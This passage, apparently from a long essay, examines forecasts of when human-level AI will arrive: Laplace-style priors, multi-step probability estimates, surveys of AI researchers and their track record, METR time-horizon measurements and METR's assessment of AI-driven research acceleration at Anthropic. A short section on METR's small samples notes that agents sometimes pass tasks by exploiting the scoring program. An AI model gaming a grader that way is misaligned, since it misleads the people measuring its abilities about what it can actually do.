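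He conceded that all his comparisons are weak and that a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more. He replied to sceptics that 70 years of failure do little to support their view. If the chance of success in the first year was 1 in 300, seventy failures lower the annual chance only to 1 in 370. Someone who gives strong AI less than a 10% chance by 2100 must have started below about 1 in 600. That starting point may be reasonable, but it means that in 1956 they would have expected the work to take around six centuries.

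### Counting effort instead of years

A year of research in 1956 involved far fewer people than a year does now, so Davidson also treated every 1% increase in total researcher-years as one attempt. He used percentages because an extra thousand researcher-years should matter more to a young field than to one that has already had a million.

For comparison he took American research as a whole, where the number of researchers grew by about 4.3% a year. Publications on AI grew by about 11% a year, which means roughly two and a half times as many attempts in each calendar year. By this measure, the 64 years up to 2020 count as about 159 ordinary years, and the 16 years from then to 2036 count as about 40. The chance by 2036 is then

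40/(300 + 159 + 40 − 1) ≈ 8%

compared with 4% when he counted calendar years from 2020.

He made a similar calculation for compute, counting every 1% increase in the size of the largest training run as an attempt. This gave a probability of about 15% for human-level AI by 2036, because he expected compute to grow very fast. Even so, his cautious scenario underestimated the growth. It assumed that the largest run in 2036 would cost $100 million, which would buy about 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP at a hundredth of 2020 prices. Grok 4's training run was already estimated to be close to that size in 2025. Faster growth does not simply raise the probability, because attempts that developers have already made without success count as failures.

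Davidson gave the three measures roughly equal weight and allowed an initial 10% for the possibility that AGI can never be built. His central estimates were an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and a 20% chance by 2100 (range 5% to 35%). When he added the assumption that nobody would build AGI by 2025, his 2036 figure fell to 4.6%. The two estimates for 2036 imply about a 96% chance of no AGI by the end of 2025 (0.92 ÷ 0.954). Dividing his 80% chance of no AGI by 2100 by that 96% gives 83%, so the same assumption lowers the 2100 figure only to about 17%.

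The probability of human-level AI within a century depends heavily on how long the field keeps growing. If the number of researchers kept rising by 11% a year, the researcher-year method would give a probability of about 34%. But there would be about 34,000 times as many researchers by the end of the century as there are now, which is hard to imagine unless machines did the research. If growth fell immediately to 4.3% a year, the probability would be about 17%.

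None of these figures reflect what people have learned about AI itself. Davidson meant them as a starting point, to be raised or lowered based on what current systems can do. In 2021, he thought his near-term figures were probably too high because the best systems were far from AGI. By the same reasoning, someone who thinks developers have since covered most of that distance would now raise the figures.

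### How much evidence the claim needs

The starting point also determines how strong the other evidence has to be. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Karnofsky discussed a reaction he had once had, that such a huge change this century is too wild to believe without extraordinary proof. He thought people usually react this way for the same reason they doubt a founder who says her start-up will be the next Google, which is that they think of all the start-ups that were not. She could still be right, but she needs good evidence that hers is different.

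Karnofsky looked for comparisons that would count equally strongly against transformative AI, including Davidson's prior, and concluded that the burden of proof was lighter than it seems. He estimated the probability of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Davidson's figures for the same years were 8%, 13% and 20%, which Karnofsky described as not much lower than his.

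That is true for 2036 but not for 2100. Raising the probability from 20% to two-thirds means raising the odds from 1:4 to 2:1, so the additional evidence has to be eight times as probable if AI arrives by 2100 as if it does not. Evidence can be that strong, but someone has to provide it. The claim that strong AI is *plausible* by 2100 needs much less evidence, because it requires a probability of only 10% and Davidson's central estimate is already higher.

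Another reason for doubt is that the world economy has grown by only a few percent a year for two centuries, while AI that automated scientific research might make it grow by 100% a year or more. Karnofsky replied that growth has mostly accelerated over history, and that one model extending this acceleration predicts explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. A critic can answer that this gives too little weight to the recent sluggish growth in the richest countries. Karnofsky accepted that this was a reason to doubt forecasts of transformative AI by 2036. It is a weaker reason to doubt strong AI, which could exist for years before the economy changed much.

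Karnofsky was also defending the much bolder claim that this may be the most important century in history. There have been at least 500 centuries of human life, and only one can be the most important. He argued that the present is unusual, partly because the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all the time before. Even so, he arrived at a starting probability of only about 1 in 1,000, roughly a hundredth of what he needed. That low probability applies only to the claim about importance, because strong AI could arrive this century even if a later century mattered more.

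Much of Karnofsky's case relied on reports from Open Philanthropy, which he helped to run. In *AI Timelines*, a companion essay, he agreed that the discussion was small and insular and that no expert consensus supported his figures. He argued that people should take the possibility seriously anyway, because a mature field of experts could take too long to develop. This may be a good reason to act on a modest probability, but it isn't evidence that the probability is higher.

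### Ten steps by 2043

Another way to make an estimate is to list everything that has to happen first and multiply the chances. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, did this for an Open Philanthropy essay contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. Both authors thought that AGI was possible and eventually likely, and Sanders worked at OpenAI. They estimated the chance of each step on the assumption that the earlier ones had succeeded:

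| Step needed by 2043 | Chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Engineers invent cheap, capable robots and build them at scale | 60% |
| Industry massively expands the supply of chips and power | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
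| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied the probabilities of ten steps and got 0.4%. They admitted that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a low number. Ten steps with an 80% chance each have a joint chance of only 11%. Multiplying is valid if all ten steps are necessary, but small errors in the individual estimates can compound into a very large one.

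Much of the low result comes from their demanding definition. They wanted machines that could do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less, and that were already in large-scale use. Strong AI in the sense used here does not need robots, a low price or vast numbers of chips. Without those three steps, their chances for algorithms and learning multiply to 24%. Multiplying by their five chances of avoiding disruption lowers this to 9%. But they expected AGI itself to provoke regulation and war, so part of that danger would come only after strong AI arrived. Their numbers therefore imply a chance of strong AI by 2043 between 9% and 24%.

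The lowest number in the table, 16% for cheap operation, depends heavily on an estimate of how much computation the brain performs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that it performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's figure of 10^15. At 10^12 operations per joule, a machine performing 10^20 operations a second would use 100 megawatts to do one person's work. At Carlsmith's figure it would use one kilowatt, about as much as a small electric heater. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed that AGI might need far less computation than a brain, but someone who accepts Carlsmith's estimate should still give this step a much higher probability.

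Another objection is that the steps are likely to succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI research turns out to be fairly easy. If it does, each of five technical steps has a 90% chance of success, and if it doesn't, each has a 25% chance. Each step then has an overall chance of about 45%, and multiplying the five gives less than 2%. The true chance that all five succeed is about 18%, because they would probably all succeed if the research were easy. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried to avoid this error by making each estimate depend on the earlier steps. For example, they assumed that a world close to AGI would build factories much faster than today's world does. Whether they adjusted enough is a matter of judgement, since nobody has experience of such a world.

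There may also be routes that avoid some of the steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that their steps were general and did not assume any particular algorithm. That reply is more convincing for some steps than for others. Learning faster than humans, for example, may not be essential, because even if a machine took five years to learn a trade, as an apprentice might, its owner could then make a million copies of it.

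Later events matter most for the steps about algorithms and chips. GPT-5's large improvement over GPT-4 on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues is a reason to raise the 60% for algorithms, but less of a reason to raise the 40% for learning, because long-term memory remained weak. The rapid growth of training runs shows that companies can obtain far more chips when they want them, though running AGI across the whole economy might take vastly more. Progress in language models is only weak evidence about robots, and a few years of history are little help in estimating the risk of war or depression up to 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected governments to intervene once capable machines threatened jobs and national security, so regulation may become a bigger obstacle as the technology improves.

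The 2043 forecast depends on its deadline as much as on its definition of AGI. A war that delayed AGI by fifteen years could easily make a forecast for 2043 wrong, but it would hardly affect one for 2126. The forecasters expected much higher chances after 2043. If disruptions only cause delay, and each of the five technical steps has an 80% chance within a century, the combined chance is 33%, even on their demanding definition. If each step has a 60% chance, the combined chance is 8%.

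Davidson tried a similar calculation in which he assumed that several independent steps remained unsolved in 2020 and applied Laplace's rule to each. With three steps, each has a 20% chance of being solved by 2036, so the chance of solving all three is 0.8%. By 2120 each has a 61% chance, and the combined chance is 22%. With five steps, the combined chance is 0.03% by 2036 and 8% by 2120. Laplace's prior is generous, but the independence assumption is harsh, because it implies that solving 997 out of 1,000 problems would give researchers no extra confidence about the last three.

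## What experts and forecasters have predicted, and how they fared

Another way to estimate when strong AI will arrive is to ask people who work on AI, or people with a good record as forecasters. Researchers have done this since 1972, so many of the dates predicted early on have passed, and we can check how accurate some of the forecasters were.

### Half a century of surveys

In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show intelligence "at adult human level". Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past forecasts for Open Philanthropy, reports that 27% expected this within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% after more than 50 years. The median forecast was therefore between 1992 and 2022.

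By 2006, predictions were more pessimistic. At a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop, the organisers asked when machines would be able to simulate learning "and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 people who voted, 41% chose more than 50 years and 41% chose never. The wording may partly explain these answers, since some voters could have counted feelings or consciousness as aspects of intelligence.

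Müller and Bostrom (2016) published those votes in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, along with their own survey from 2012 and 2013. They invited 549 people from four groups, and 170 replied. The median respondent saw a 50% chance by 2040 of machines that could carry out most human professions. Of those 170, 72 had attended AGI conferences and presumably found the idea promising. But the median was 2050 among the 29 who replied from a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors, so the enthusiasts probably moved the overall result by no more than about a decade.

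Katja Grace has led the four largest surveys of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and discusses them in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. All four use the strict wording of HLMI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) explains how the team calculated the 2023 survey's date for HLMI. Each respondent gave three points, such as the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of it. The team fitted a curve to each person's points, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%.

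The 2024 survey results came out only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses and about 10% of people replied, leaving 1,580 respondents after the team removed those it had invited by mistake.

Three newer sources use looser or different definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the views of a standing panel of AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records at predicting world events. Metaculus, a website, combines volunteers' forecasts. The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% of them thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three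 to five years.

| Asked in | Who answered | What has to happen | Year of 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 67 computer scientists | Computers show adult human intelligence | Between 1992 and 2022 |
| 2012–13 | 170 people in four groups | Machines do most human professions as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| 2016 | Authors at leading AI conferences | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
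| 2022 | 738 such authors | The same | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 such authors | The same | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 such authors | The same | 2042 |
| April–May 2026 | Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| July 2026 | About 1,900 Metaculus users | Someone builds the first "general AI system" | 2032 |
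| October 2026 | 103 AI researchers | AI matches a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks | About 2029 to 2031 |

Only the four rows from 2016 to 2024 are worded similarly enough to show a trend. Over those eight years, the predicted date moved 19 years earlier, and the expected wait shrank from 45 years to 18. Most of the change came between 2022 and 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

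The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The panel's median date of 2050 applies only if that happens, so the two figures imply about a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), rather than 50%.

The Cybernews poll is small, and some of its answers seem to conflict. In it, 52.4% of the researchers thought AGI still needed a fundamental breakthrough, yet 66% thought it already existed or would within five years, so at least 18% must have held both views. They may expect the breakthrough soon, but the timing of breakthroughs is very hard to predict.

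### Tasks, occupations and 69 years

In the 2023 survey, some respondents forecast when machines would be able to do every task (HLMI), and others forecast when machines would be able to do every occupation (full automation of labour). The first group's forecast was 2047 and the second group's was 2116, which is strange because machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation.

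Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so the others may have allowed for wars and other disasters. That could easily add some years, but they would have had to be very pessimistic for it to add 69.

The people who got the occupations question also had to think about particular jobs first. They estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last. Thinking about such a difficult job may have made them less optimistic than the people asked about "every task", who could answer without picturing any particular one.

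People may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Their answers about which jobs would be automated last are some evidence against this. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences, healthcare, management and the arts, and few people seem to have had manual trades in mind. Another possibility is that they estimated when society would let machines take over, although they were asked to consider only what would be feasible.

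The gap shrank from 104 years in 2022 to 69 in 2023 and 56 in the 2024 survey, where the answer to the occupations question was 2098.

A smaller change of wording also affected the forecasts. When Grace and colleagues named a probability and asked for the year, respondents put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 17 years away, compared with 34 years when the survey named a year and asked for the probability. Grace and colleagues give the two versions equal weight because nobody knows which is more accurate. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else.

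The most worrying sign is that the forecasts depend so little on each other. Between 2022 and 2023, researchers' forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier, but their dates for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. If the researchers had worked out the HLMI date from the steps towards it, the two shifts should have been closer in size. A general sense that AI was speeding up seems to have changed the HLMI date much more than the task dates.

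Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, in the journal version of the 2023 paper, checked for this kind of bias and found that most groups of researchers had replied at similar rates. This suggests that the results weren't skewed much by who didn't reply, but it can't correct for the fact that people who expect AI to succeed are more likely to choose a career in it. The sample may also be biased in the other direction. Portfolio notes that staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which Grace's team draws its names.

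### Always twenty years away

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested the common joke that human-level AI has been twenty years away for the last sixty years. They used a collection of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

The predictions came in many forms, so Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He used the middle of a range, or the year to which someone had given a 50% chance. Some people had predicted AI slightly below human level and others AI far above it. He used their dates unchanged because the two kinds of prediction were about equally common. He had to use his judgement for phrases such as "during this century", which could mean a range or a deadline.

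Experts put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead in 21 of their 62 predictions (34%), and non-experts, such as journalists and novelists, did so in 13 of 33 (39%). The two groups' other predictions were also similar, and the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed resembled those of both groups. Experts often disagreed with each other by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise in AI did not seem to help people predict when human-level AI would arrive.

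They also tested the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 put AI's arrival within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the theory fit the data poorly.

The evidence for the joke that human-level AI is always about 20 years away is weaker than its popularity suggests. Two-thirds of the experts gave some other date, and a collection of published predictions leaves out people who didn't think the question was worth answering publicly. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in one collection came from just three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and a set of interviews from 2011 and 2012. The survey forecasts haven't stayed constant either. Grace's respondents put high-level machine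 intelligence (HLMI) 45 years away in 2016, 38 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024. Eighteen years is close to what the joke predicts, though, and only the next few surveys can show whether the forecast stays there.

Armstrong and Sotala had a good explanation for why experts do so poorly. People become good at judgements when they make many similar ones and soon find out whether they were right. Human-level AI arrives once, if at all, so nobody can practise predicting it. This explanation applies much less to forecasts about the next year or two, of which there are now many.

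### Too early, then too late

Some founders of AI expected human-level AI far too soon. In 1960 Herbert Simon, who had helped write some of the first AI programs, predicted that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that an explosion of machine intelligence would come in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date to 1994, give or take ten years.

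Muehlhauser read these predictions in their original context and thinks people exaggerate how extreme and how common they were. Simon added that humans would keep an economic advantage in rough physical work, some kinds of problem-solving and jobs that involve dealing with people face to face, so he may not have meant human-level AI. The most quoted prediction, that a machine would have the intelligence of an average person in "three to eight years", comes from a 1970 *Life* magazine article that attributed it to Minsky. Minsky denied saying it, and the article contained at least one clear error, giving Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald".

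Others were far more careful. John McCarthy, who gave the field its name, said in 1977 that human-level AI would take between five and 500 years. Even near the end of what Muehlhauser considers the peak of the hype, 42% of the computer scientists Michie polled expected it to take more than 50 years. After about 1973, few experts spoke of human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The next boom, in the early 1980s, was mostly about *expert systems*, narrow programs that apply a specialist's rules to jobs such as configuring computer orders.

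Several of the most able AI researchers expected human-level AI within about twenty years and were wrong by at least forty years, but the field as a whole has not promised it every decade. Their machines had far less computing power than the brain, by every estimate made since, and the researchers had no way of telling how hard the remaining problems were.

In the last two years forecasters have mostly made the opposite mistake and underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened by October 2026. He included his own forecasts, which were higher than most other people's on the first two tests below. In March 2025 he had argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030.

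| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs | Most forecasters: about 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
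| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months took six to 18 months. Taking three times as long adds only a year to a six-month promise, but it would add 20 years to a promise of AGI in ten years.

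The largest miss was in mathematics. In the December 2024 survey, AI researchers put the median date for AI to solve a famous unsolved problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, at about 2054, compared with about 2050 a year before. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven, on the equations that describe how fluids move. Mathematicians may need several years to confirm it. Todd had given a 7% chance of this by the end of 2027.

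He says he underestimated the pace of AI progress because of two mistakes. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and he wrongly expected the pace to fall halfway back to the old rate. He also misjudged how scores rise on hard tests. A system that goes from 2% to 4% has doubled its score, and an equivalent improvement from 10% would take it to 20%, not 12%.

These results are a good reason to distrust anyone who says that forecasts of AI are always hype. But there were fewer independent failures than there are wrong rows in the table, because a forecaster who expected the faster trend to fade would have got nearly every row wrong for that one reason. Most people on the panel also correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now. Todd thinks his own forecast for AI revenue may turn out too high.

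Simon and Minsky were wrong about when machines would match people in general, while recent forecasters were wrong about scores, sales and particular problems. A forecaster can underestimate progress on every milestone and still overestimate how close the milestones bring us to strong AI. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and many of his colleagues believed that whoever understood great chess would understand the core of human thought. A computer did beat the world champion forty years later, but it could only play chess. FrontierMath might be another such test, although the systems that do well on it can also write programs and hold conversations.

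### The forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project is a small research group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own research and improves explosively. Todd estimates that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts of the period.

In the group's new forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work and beat top human experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028. Strong AI only has to match ordinary people, so their chance of strong AI by then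 should be at least as high.

Their main reason was that METR, which tests AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past and that AI was responsible for most of the increase. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, they had calculated a less than 4% chance of this happening by November, even with the most aggressive version of their model.

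They then tried several ways of projecting the date:

- Extending the recent trend in AI's "research taste", roughly its judgement about which experiments are worth running, gave July or September 2027.
- Extending the share of research work that Anthropic had automated gave late 2027.
- Extending what AI company staff reported about how much AI sped up their work gave mid-2028.
- Keeping only the runs of their old model that matched METR's estimate gave February 2027.

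The close agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods use METR's estimate or figures that AI companies report about themselves. An error in either would affect several dates at once. METR's range was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and its figure for AI's share of the speed-up was a guess. Lifland and colleagues also reused the old model just after it had failed badly, before they had worked out why. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they said their work might contain errors, though they doubted that any would change the main conclusion.

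The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development much. Lifland and colleagues hope somebody will, and call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If that happened and 2027 passed without a superhuman AI researcher, the forecast would not have been wrong.

Well-informed people produced both this forecast and the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, only about six months apart. The forecast gives roughly even odds of AI that beats top experts before 2028, while the survey panel gives about 40% by 2050 for a standard that is, if anything, lower. Part of the difference may come from METR's estimate, which the panel could not have seen. But Armstrong and Sotala found the same kind of disagreement in 2012, and it remains despite far more data.

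### A century compared with a year

The record is a poor guide to any particular year but a much better one to the century. Suppose that today's forecasters are as over-optimistic as Simon, whose date of 1980 has already been wrong for 46 years. Adding 46 years to the 2042 of the latest researcher survey gives 2088, and adding them to the panel's 2050 gives 2096. Both are still before 2100. (The occupations question is the exception, since its date was 2098 to begin with.)

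The timing claim requires only a 10% chance by 2100, and the survey forecasts easily exceed that. Even in the 2023 occupations question, which put the 50% point as late as 2116, the average forecast reached 10% by 2037. Few people in the field now think human-level AI will never come. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 4% of respondents said there would never be a year with a 50% chance of it, and 3.9% of the researchers in the Cybernews poll said AGI was impossible. A much larger share, 41%, voted "never" in 2006, though they were answering a harder question.

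Experts' inability to predict when human-level AI will arrive is some reason to doubt their forecasts for the century, but they can still know a good deal about whether anything makes the problem unsolvable. Setting the surveys aside still leaves estimates like Davidson's, which gave a 17% chance by 2100 without asking anyone's opinion about AI.

It would be a mistake either to rely on the 2027 forecast or to dismiss it as hype. Forecasts that name a single year have usually been wrong, but the most recent wrong ones were mostly too cautious, so a government that made no plans for human-level AI before 2040 would be ignoring those recent errors. If 2027 passes without a superhuman AI researcher, and nobody has slowed the work down, Lifland and colleagues will have to revise their views substantially. Someone who started from Davidson's central case would barely need to update, because one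 more year without success adds little evidence to the previous seventy.

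## What measured progress says about the distance left

Another way to judge whether human-level AI will arrive in 2027 or much later is to measure what AI systems can do and how quickly they improve. These measurements are good evidence of how fast AI is improving but weaker evidence of how far it still has to go, because nobody knows how a machine that could do all intellectual work would score on today's tests.

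### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures a model's ability by its *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though the model itself may need only a few minutes.

METR first times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, that take anything from a few seconds to many hours. AI Directory gives building a web app as an example. METR then sets the same tasks to a model running as an *agent*, which means that it can use a computer and take many steps without help. Finally, METR fits a curve to the successes and failures:

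p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

Here *p* is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the right-hand side is 1, so *p* is 50%.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives two points on one such curve. The 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. These points imply a β of about 0.58, at which the model would complete just over 70% of one-hour tasks and about 30% of 20-hour tasks. A model can therefore fail at many tasks shorter than its 50% horizon and still finish some that are much longer.

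METR revised its tasks in January 2026, which raised the figure for Opus 4.5 slightly. Its published series now runs as follows:

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
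| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | At least 16 hours |

The recent figures are very uncertain. The upper end of METR's original range for Opus 4.5 was over 20 hours. For Opus 4.6, METR first estimated 14.5 hours, with a range from 6 to 98, then corrected its method and lowered the estimate to about 12. The same correction would lower the figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 by up to a fifth.

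### From two working days to a working year

Between 2019 and 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. More recent estimates are closer to four. If the doubling continues, the time needed to reach a longer horizon is

months = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ present horizon)

Mythos Preview's 16-hour horizon would have to double 3.4 times to reach a working month of about 167 hours, and about seven times to reach a working year of 2,000 hours. The table also shows the results for 80% success, starting from the horizon of about three hours that models reached in April 2026.

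| Target | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Working month, 50% success | 14 months (2027) | 24 months (2028) |
| Working year, 50% success | 28 months (2028) | 49 months (2030) |
| Working month, 80% success | 23 months (2028) | 41 months (2029) |
| Working year, 80% success | 38 months (2029) | 66 months (2031) |

All eight dates fall within about five years, and they depend little on the starting point. If the true horizon of Mythos Preview was only eight hours, each 50% date would come just one doubling time later. The bigger uncertainties are whether the doubling will continue and what a long horizon on these tasks would mean.

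METR has few long tasks, because someone has to pay a skilled person to complete each one. The Decoder pointed out how little data there was for Opus 4.5, citing just 14 samples. If a model passes 7 of 14 tasks, its true success rate could easily be anywhere from 27% to 73%. METR has since added longer tasks, but it still considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable, so it can't reliably track the doublings between there and a working month.

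Cheating makes small samples harder to interpret. An agent sometimes passes a task by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work. Suppose a model passes 9 of 14 tasks but cheats on two of those 9. Its success rate is 64% if the testers accept the cheating, 50% if they count it as failure and 58% if they drop those two tasks. The estimated horizon changes with that choice.

Even 80% success is far below what most employers expect. Extending the Opus 4.5 curve to 99% success gives a horizon of about seven seconds. That figure is extrapolated from only two points, so it can't be taken literally, but it shows that a model can have an impressive 50% horizon and still need constant checking. An employer can sometimes compensate by running the model several times and keeping the best result. That works for a program with good tests but is much harder with a business strategy.

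The tasks are also tidier than most work. They have clear instructions and a definite test of success, whereas an employee often has to find out what the problem is, whom to ask and when the result is good enough. If the skills needed for messy work improve along with those the tasks measure, models will reach strong AI somewhat later than the table suggests. If those skills depend on something that training on tidy tasks doesn't provide, such as the long-term memory that GPT-5 lacked, the horizon could reach a working year of well-specified programming without strong AI.

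### Combining many tests into one index

A test stops measuring progress once models score near its maximum. FrontierMath has little room left for improvement, and the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 may have none, depending on which of two disputed scores one accepts. Epoch AI therefore combines many tests into a single Capabilities Index. It estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability, so it can compare models that never took the same tests. GPT-4 scored about 126 on this index in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Scores rose about 10 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and about 16 a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

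Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of progress and checked which best predicted results left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which the paper attributed to *reasoning models*, systems that work through a problem at length before answering. A new kind of model can raise the pace of progress once without making it keep rising. Epoch AI's estimates show the index growing fairly steadily since 2024, at 14 or 15 points a year.

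No point on the scale marks human-level ability, so the index can't show how many points remain. It is more useful for finding out whether progress is still speeding up, and the best evidence on that comes from models the public has never used.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. The work lasted from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's Spanish-language news report *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's list of what Anthropic shared, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, staff surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive.

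METR's main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. It showed that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After weighing this with its other evidence, METR estimated that the pace was about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3. Lifland and colleagues used this estimate.

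The result depends heavily on *internal models*, which a company has trained and uses but hasn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's data included three of them, whose training finished between July and October 2026. An earlier estimate, published with Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7. Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher because it included newer unreleased models. A few points at the end of a line can change its slope a lot, but anyone who looked only at released models would have missed part of the acceleration.

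METR was confident that training compute had not grown any faster than before. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a wave of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but that none of these accounts for how long it has lasted. METR's best guess was that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If that is right, Anthropic would be progressing only about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI, rather than 1.9 times.

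So far, AI has mostly helped researchers instead of replacing them. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarises METR's view that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR did see signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary from Tech Trenches, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that AI could not yet build its own successor but might be able to "in the near future".

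Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR disclosed that most of the evidence it found most informative had been removed, including most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

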